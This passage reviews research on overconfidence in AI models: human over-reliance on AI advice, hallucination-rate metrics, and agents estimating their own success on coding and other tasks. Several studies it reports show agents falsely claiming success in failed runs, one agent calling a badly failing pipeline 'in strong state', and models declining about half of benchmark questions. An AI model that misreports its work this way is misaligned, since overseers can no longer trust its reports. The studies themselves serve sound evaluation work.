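Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so relying on it was nearly always a mistake.

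In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. When the advice appeared automatically, the rates were similar, at 35% without AI and 1% with it. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76. If those ratings are treated as percentages, the participants' own overconfidence gap grew from about 2 points to 66.

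Financial incentives helped only a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. With AI available, they were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost more than 6 cents per question on average. In a later experiment, participants were reminded of the stakes before every question, and those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

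Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so hedged advice might have done less harm. But if merely seeing an answer has such a large effect, giving no answer may protect people more than hedging one.

### Showing people a probability

If confident wording misleads people, showing them the model's probability of being right might help. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared this with other ways of presenting an AI's answer. They gave 100 students ten puzzles each, which involved finding the missing panel of a visual pattern. One group of 20 worked without AI. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, or the AI's probability for every option. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

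The researchers counted how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one instead. People who saw probabilities did so 37.5% of the time (30 of 80 opportunities), compared with 16.2% (13 of 80) for those who saw a written explanation. The differences among the four groups with AI were not statistically significant (*p* = .055). If the format made no difference, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 5.5% of the time.

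Another weakness of the comparison is that the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles, while the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People may have found one system's mistakes easier to spot than the other's.

The order was reversed on logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Another 80 students saw the same mix of six right and four wrong answers, all from ChatGPT-5.

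| Information shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Corrected wrong answers (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The accuracy advantage for the model's explanations is large. The result for corrections is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections and accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

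Overconfidence may partly explain why probabilities helped so little here. Cohen and colleagues report that the AI often spread its probability over several options on the visual puzzles, but frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the logic questions. Showing people 98% beside a wrong answer gives them no reason to check it. But the tasks and models also differed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of overconfidence.

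Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment with 27 students, accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37% to 50% when the AI's answer appeared, then stayed level when an explanation followed. The students' confidence rose only after the explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Those clues helped because, unlike a uniformly confident tone, they bore on whether the particular answer was right.

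### What reaches users who never see a percentage

Critics can object that the overconfidence gap measures something most users never see, since users seldom ask for a model's confidence as a percentage and models seldom give it unprompted. A model could state 95% confidence on a benchmark but hedge in conversation, or the other way round.

The gap could still be a useful warning if stated confidence correlated with the signals users do see, but the evidence is mixed. Models tend to state low confidence when they decline a question. But Qwen3-4B expressed false certainty far more often in numbers than in words, so its numerical confidence would have been a poor guide to how certain its prose sounded.

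Another approach is to assess the replies themselves. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, does this for several leading chatbots. Full Fact's staff asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the replies by hand on five criteria. One criterion, transparency, includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion, so a poor mark doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot was overconfident.

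Reading the replies can reveal problems that percentages don't show. Several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A user in Scotland could get a fluent answer that gives the English rule without saying that it doesn't apply in Scotland. Asking daily also showed that some answers changed over time, which someone who asks once cannot see. With only 22 questions, the method is better for finding such failures than for ranking models.

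### Answering instead of declining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which is easier to count than hedges. Raters in the five-language study agreed only moderately on how strong a phrase was, and the prompt had told the models to include such phrases. Artificial Analysis uses a factual test, AA-Omniscience, for the part of its Intelligence Index that rewards avoiding hallucination. The test avoids both problems by recording whether a model answers or declines when it cannot give the right answer.

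Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions in 42 subjects. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then sorts the replies. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

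hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get fully right.

Leading models had very different rates in autumn 2026 on a revised version with 3,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis runs once per model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the others.

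| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4 |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the same test, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its high rate. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, even though it was told to answer only if confident. As with stated confidence, a likely cause is training and grading that reward guessing.

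It would be a mistake to read 59% as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's results show how far apart the two figures can be. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a net score of 48, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. If *c* is the share correct, a hallucination rate of 50% makes the share incorrect 0.5 × (1 − *c*), so:

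*c* − 0.5 × (1 − *c*) = 0.48

This gives about 65% correct and 17% incorrect, with the rest declined or partially correct. So roughly one in five of the definite answers was wrong, not one in two.

Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for very different quantities. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's own rates for the two models as 12.2% and 4.2%. Both companies found a large improvement, but their rates are so far apart that the definitions, the questions or both must differ.

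The choice of denominator alone can greatly change a hallucination rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions, but Llama declined far more of the rest, so its hallucination rate was 30.0%, compared with Gemma's 58.7%. Artificial Analysis' formula, which excludes correct answers from the denominator, would give about 49% and 96% for the same results.

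A model with a lower hallucination rate does not necessarily give more reliable answers. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku was correct on 16% of questions with a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5 was correct on 39% with a rate of 81%. Leaving out partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. But Haiku gave fewer wrong answers in total, about 22 per 100 questions against GPT-5's 49.

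A model could also reach a perfect hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. None came close to declining everything, but excessive caution is a problem on other tests. In *KGHaluBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% of the questions and a small open model from OpenAI declined 56%. People who get no answer half the time may well switch to a model that always answers.

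### Two models and three measures

A model's result on one measure is a poor guide to its result on another. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% on one task and almost no overconfidence gap on another, which was judging portraits. The measures can also give conflicting results for the same answers.

Suppose models C and D each face 100 questions and answer 50 correctly. Model C answers every question. It words 40 answers strongly, with a stated confidence of 95%, and all 40 are right. It hedges the other 60, with a stated confidence of 20%, and 10 of those are right. Model D declines 40 questions and words its other 60 answers strongly, with a stated confidence of 95%. Ten of those 60 are wrong.

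| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
| Overconfidence gap, answered questions only | 0 points | +12 points |
| Strongly worded answers that are wrong | 0% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% |

Model C does better on the overconfidence gap and in its wording, but model D has a far lower hallucination rate. A careful reader would prefer model C because it hedges every one of its mistakes. Someone who ignores hedges would accept 50 mistakes from model C and 10 from model D.

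Most people fall between these extremes. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, participants relied on strongly worded English replies 66% of the time. At that rate, they would accept between 6 and 7 of model D's mistakes. To accept as few of model C's mistakes, they would have to accept no more than 13% of its hedged answers. If they accepted hedged answers half as often as strongly worded ones, they would accept about 17 of model C's mistakes, even though its overconfidence gap is zero.

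## When agents act on their own estimates of success

Someone who reads a model's answer can decide whether to check it. An agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files, often has to decide for itself whether to check its work. It also chooses whether to take on a task, keep going, ask for help or report that it has finished. If it bases those choices on an inflated estimate of success, its overconfidence can do damage even if nobody reads the estimate.

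### When a task is worth attempting

Suppose success earns a reward *R*, failure costs *C*, and declining earns nothing. If *p* is the probability of success, an attempt is worth on average:

*p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*R* + *C*)

If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, the agent should attempt any task it has more than a 50% chance of completing. If failure costs $9, the threshold rises to 90%. The scoring rule with confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks uses the same formula.

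An agent that takes its own confidence at face value can lose money even if that confidence ranks its answers perfectly, as model A's does. Model A states 95% on the 40% of tasks it can do and 85% on the rest. If it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, a task looks profitable at any confidence above 50%, so it accepts everything. It then fails on 60% of the tasks and loses an average of $0.20 per task, although its stated confidence implies an average profit of $0.78. With a cut-off at 90%, it would accept only the tasks it can do and earn $0.40 per task offered.

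The table shows the average gain or loss per task offered when success earns $1 and the cost of failure varies. Model B's stated confidence is 40% on every task, and its accuracy is also 40%.

| Cost of failure | Threshold | Model A at face value | Model A with a 90% cut-off | Model B at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 20% | +$0.25 | +$0.40 | +$0.25 |
| $1 | 50% | −$0.20 | +$0.40 | $0 |
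| $4 | 80% | −$2.00 | +$0.40 | $0 |
| $9 | 90% | +$0.40 | +$0.40 | $0 |

Model A's losses grow with the cost of failure until the threshold passes 85%, when it starts declining the tasks it can't do and its overconfidence becomes harmless. An error in an estimate matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The average loss is then the sum of *R* and *C* multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. An overconfidence gap that causes large losses in one job can therefore be harmless in another.

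### Predicting success on coding tasks

In three experiments presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can predict which tasks they can do. The first experiment used 1,140 programming tasks, each requiring a short Python function that passes a set of tests. The model read each task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, before writing any code. The researchers warned it that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The model then wrote the function in response to a separate prompt.

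The researchers plotted each model's overconfidence gap beside its AUROC. Every model was overconfident despite the warning, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking. Claude models improved as their general capability rose, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor who received nine offers, one after another. Each offer paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. In a single reply, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. If it declined, it learned nothing about the task.

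Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could do and 193 that none of them could. They then built one run for every possible sequence of doable and undoable tasks across nine offers, for a total of 2⁹ = 512 runs. Half of the offers were therefore bound to fail. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that judged every task correctly would earn $4.50 per run. Leaving out the tasks on which models differed probably made the choices easier than those a real contractor would face.

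All the models stayed overconfident even after repeated failures. Some, particularly Claude models, substantially lowered their estimates as failures accumulated, and their decisions improved significantly. More capable models tended to learn better, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The instructions helped by telling the models that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. An agent in ordinary use may not get that hint and may never find out that it has failed.

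The models made poor decisions mainly because their estimates of success were inaccurate. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for the estimated chance of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and the models followed these thresholds closely. The models were also risk-averse. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent maximizing average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%, but these models accepted only at higher estimates. This risk aversion offset part of their overconfidence, and it also meant that a modest fall in their estimates led them to decline many more contracts.

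Barkan and colleagues describe these decisions as approximately rational, given the inflated estimates. One of their two tests provides little evidence for this. They calculated how much each model valued each level of profit, *u*(*w*), by assuming that a model at its threshold *T* was indifferent between accepting and declining:

*T* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *T*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

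They then checked that the value rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent. But the formula guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so the models could not have failed the check. The close match between estimates and decisions is better evidence, though each model wrote its decision immediately after its estimate and may have just kept the two consistent.

### Estimates made during the work

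In the third experiment, agents worked on longer jobs, trying to fix 499 reported problems in real software projects with up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) on each. They estimated their chance of success after every tool call and once more after submitting their work. Agents were told that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than success at the task.

Every model was overconfident, and several became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, significantly reduced its overconfidence. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others on the overconfidence gap or AUROC, and sometimes did worse.

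The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which separated those tasks from the ones they went on to fail. It then rose gradually on the failed tasks, which narrowed the gap. Several Sonnet models ranked tasks significantly better when they reviewed their submitted work. All the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 got better at ranking tasks as they worked.

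Barkan and colleagues list several limitations, including the ban on hidden reasoning in the first two experiments. Stated confidence might differ from whatever guides a model's choices, although the contract decisions suggest that the two match. The researchers also didn't compare the models with people, since paying programmers to attempt hundreds of long tasks would be very expensive.

### Changing the timing and the instructions

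Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three later models on 100 harder software-repair tasks. One agent did the work and another, running the same model, judged it. Before the work, the judge could read the project's files but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it saw the proposed fix and estimated the chance that the fix was correct. In a third version, the judge first had to search the fix for bugs.

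| Model and success rate | Estimate | Gap (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | +35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | +39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | +26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | +77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | +55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | +40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | +37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
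| | After | +34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | +20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted 99% before the work began and 77% after seeing the fixes. All nine Brier scores are worse than the score a model would get by stating its true success rate every time (between 0.17 and 0.23).

Seeing the finished fix did not improve the ranking. For all three models, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.09 higher for estimates made before the work, though with only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is significant on its own. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the judge and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the judge gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right setting would be hard to identify without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy fix, it gave 82%, but the fix failed.

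Looking for bugs reduced the gap for every model, but for different reasons. Compared with the ordinary review, it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones, a nearly uniform shift that did not improve the AUROC. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successful fixes and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests the search revealed real faults. Neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

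For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error of the ordinary review to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But the ordinary review's estimates barely distinguished good fixes from bad ones, so the correction has to move almost every estimate close to the 35% success rate. If an agent gained $1 for accepting a good fix and lost $1 for accepting a bad one, it would use the corrected estimates to reject nearly every fix, including the good ones.

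A second opinion from a different model was little help. Before the work, all three models gave the same answer about whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared judgments were right. After the bug search, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those judgments were right. In a small test of 25 tasks, models also judged each other's fixes. GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 points more confident in its own fixes than in Gemini's, but Gemini was 19 points more confident in GPT's fixes than in its own. A preference for their own work therefore can't explain the models' overconfidence.

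The judges also estimated success from unfinished attempts. Each cell in the next table gives the gap in points, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three-quarters done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +32, 0.53 | +28, 0.51 | +12, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +65, 0.49 | +58, 0.64 | +45, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +31, 0.62 | +10, 0.52 | −10, 0.52 |

Kaddour and colleagues call this loss of confidence "cold feet". It mostly did not indicate whether an attempt would succeed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points on average) than on attempts that failed (38 points). An agent that stopped work when these estimates dropped would have abandoned attempts that were going to succeed at least as readily as those that were going to fail.

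This result seems to conflict with the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues found, but the methods, models and tasks differed. The agents in that study assessed their own work as they went along, while the judges here were told to look for signs of confusion in unfinished work that was not their own.

### Agents in late 2026

More recent agents are still mostly overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and two models with 9 billion each on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server. For each task, the researchers compared the average of five estimates the model made beforehand of its chance of success with its success rate over up to 32 attempts, which largely removes the luck of a single attempt.

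| Model | Easier set: success (%) | Easier set: gap (points) | Harder set: success (%) | Harder set: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | +13 | 62.3 | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | +22 | 31.5 | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | +38 | 21.6 | +41 |

These models adjusted well to difficulty. Tmax-9B's success rate was about 24 points lower on the harder set, but its gap grew by only 2 points, so its estimates must have fallen by about 22. Its main problem was overestimating its success on both sets. Averages can still hide serious mistakes about particular tasks. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

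Qwen3.5-9B also estimated its success on one task more accurately before attempting it than afterward. It predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but when it reviewed them, it judged 31 successful.

During a task, an agent's estimate of success depends on whether it has noticed what its actions did. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models control a simulated body in household tasks such as putting a key on a table. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress without an error message, so the agents had to detect this from what they saw. Their forecasts of the final result became more accurate as they worked, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often missed setbacks and reported progress when nothing had changed, and these mistakes raised their confidence further. Their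 confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish their right judgements from their wrong ones.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, reports the same problem. One agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its system was scoring about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to improve. The agent made such comments after changing code or launching a job, before it had checked any results.

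An agent that has finished a task may not recognise that it failed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents that had rebuilt a program from scratch to predict their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting more than 90% when it had scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points, but it did very well on these tasks, which left little room to overestimate. On one program that both newer models failed badly, each predicted about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%. An agent that usually underestimates its scores can therefore still greatly overestimate them when it fails. The agents predicted scores rather than probabilities of success, so these gaps aren't directly comparable with the others.

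Agents that fail often claim to have succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined nearly 12,000 agent runs on two benchmarks. In some settings, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs, but in a telecoms setting they did so in only 3%. Coding agents that explicitly reported whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs. Language models that read the records were poor at spotting these false claims, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 on the larger benchmark. A simple program that counted words reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so the records contained clues that the language models didn't use.

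*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested recent models as reviewers that accepted or rejected coding work instead of giving a percentage. The last column is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so a reviewer that decided at random would score about 0 and a perfect one 1.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted (%) | Correct work rejected (%) | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
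| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6 | 57.1 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 0.01 |

GPT-6 Astra accepted far less wrong work than Claude Opus 5.5, but only because it rejected more of both correct and wrong work. Which reviewer is better depends on how much it costs to accept wrong work. Suppose that half the work is correct and that accepting a correct piece earns $1. If accepting a wrong piece costs $1, Opus 5.5 earns about 8 cents per piece reviewed and Astra earns less than 1 cent. If accepting a wrong piece costs $4, Opus 5.5 loses $1.08 per piece and Astra loses $0.60, so rejecting everything would be better than using either reviewer because it would lose nothing.

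### Choosing among tasks

Some decisions need only a ranking. A developer who can attempt only ten of a hundred tasks wants the ten most likely to succeed, and the model's percentages can all be too high without affecting that choice, as long as their order is right.

Khaitan and colleagues, for example, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose which open conjectures to attempt, keeping only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly formulated, and the model resolved 9 of the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Choosing 17 conjectures at random would have produced fewer than two results on average.

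The ranking could not show whether those 17 attempts were worth making. If each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, the 4 successes and 13 failures would lose $9 overall, although the model's estimates implied a substantial profit. The attempts would be profitable only if a success earned more than 3.25 times what a failure lost. The ranking is also uncertain, because there were only nine successes in total and some relied on the same idea.

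Training can improve how well an agent's confidence separates likely successes from likely failures, as well as the overall level of that confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its chance of completing the task. The training rewarded estimates that came close to the final outcome. In a text-based household simulation, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In three sets of recorded runs, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

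Much of this ability came from simple clues. In two of the three sets, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success better than the trained estimates did. Hathidara also compared different attempts at the same task, to check whether the estimates reflected how an attempt was going or only how hard the task was. The trained agent's estimates identified the tasks it was likely to fail from the first step, but they were much worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones. Such estimates would be more useful for deciding whether to hand over a task at the start than for deciding whether to stop a run that has gone wrong.

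### Is a smaller gap always safer?

Lowering all of an overconfident agent's estimates by the same amount shrinks its gap, but can improve its decisions, worsen them or leave them unchanged. The table shows the effect on model A when a success earns $1 and a failure loses $1.

| Estimates lowered by | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Tasks accepted | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
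| 0 points | 95% or 85% | 49 | All | −$0.20 |
| 30 points | 65% or 55% | 19 | All | −$0.20 |
| 40 points | 55% or 45% | 9 | Only those it can do | +$0.40 |
| 49 points | 46% or 36% | 0 | None | $0 |

Cutting the gap from 49 points to 19 doesn't change what the agent does, because its stated confidence is above the threshold in both cases. The agent does best with a gap of 9 points. When the gap reaches zero, it declines every task, including the ones it would certainly complete.

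Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chances of success at several points during software repair. From the first check to the last, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy shrank from 31 points to 10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52. The later estimates were hardly better than chance at showing which attempts to stop, although a report that gave only the gap would show a clear improvement.

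There is a good argument for preferring underconfidence anyway. If an agent might delete a company's records, a needless request for approval costs a few minutes, while a confident mistake could cost years of work. When failure is so much worse than delay, a lower estimate is usually the safer error. But the argument assumes that declining costs little. If declining itself costs *D*, the agent should attempt the task when:

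*p* > (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*R* + *C*)

If an agent gains $1 when an action succeeds and loses $1 when it fails, it should act only when the chance of success is above 50%. If doing nothing costs $0.50, that threshold falls to 25%. An agent that monitors a failing power supply may do more harm by waiting than by trying a repair that has only a 40% chance of working. Frequent requests for approval also do harm if people start to grant them without looking.

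A perfectly calibrated agent can also make bad decisions if it has the wrong costs. Suppose a success earns $1 and a failure costs the user $9, but the agent treats a failure as costing only $1. It will accept a task with a 60% chance of success, expecting to gain $0.20 on average, and the user will lose $3.00 on average. Closing the overconfidence gap corrects the probability in the decision rule but does not change the reward or the cost. Accurate self-assessment could also help a misused or misaligned system choose when to act. Its benefits therefore depend on whose goals the agent serves, which cannot be measured by comparing confidence with accuracy.
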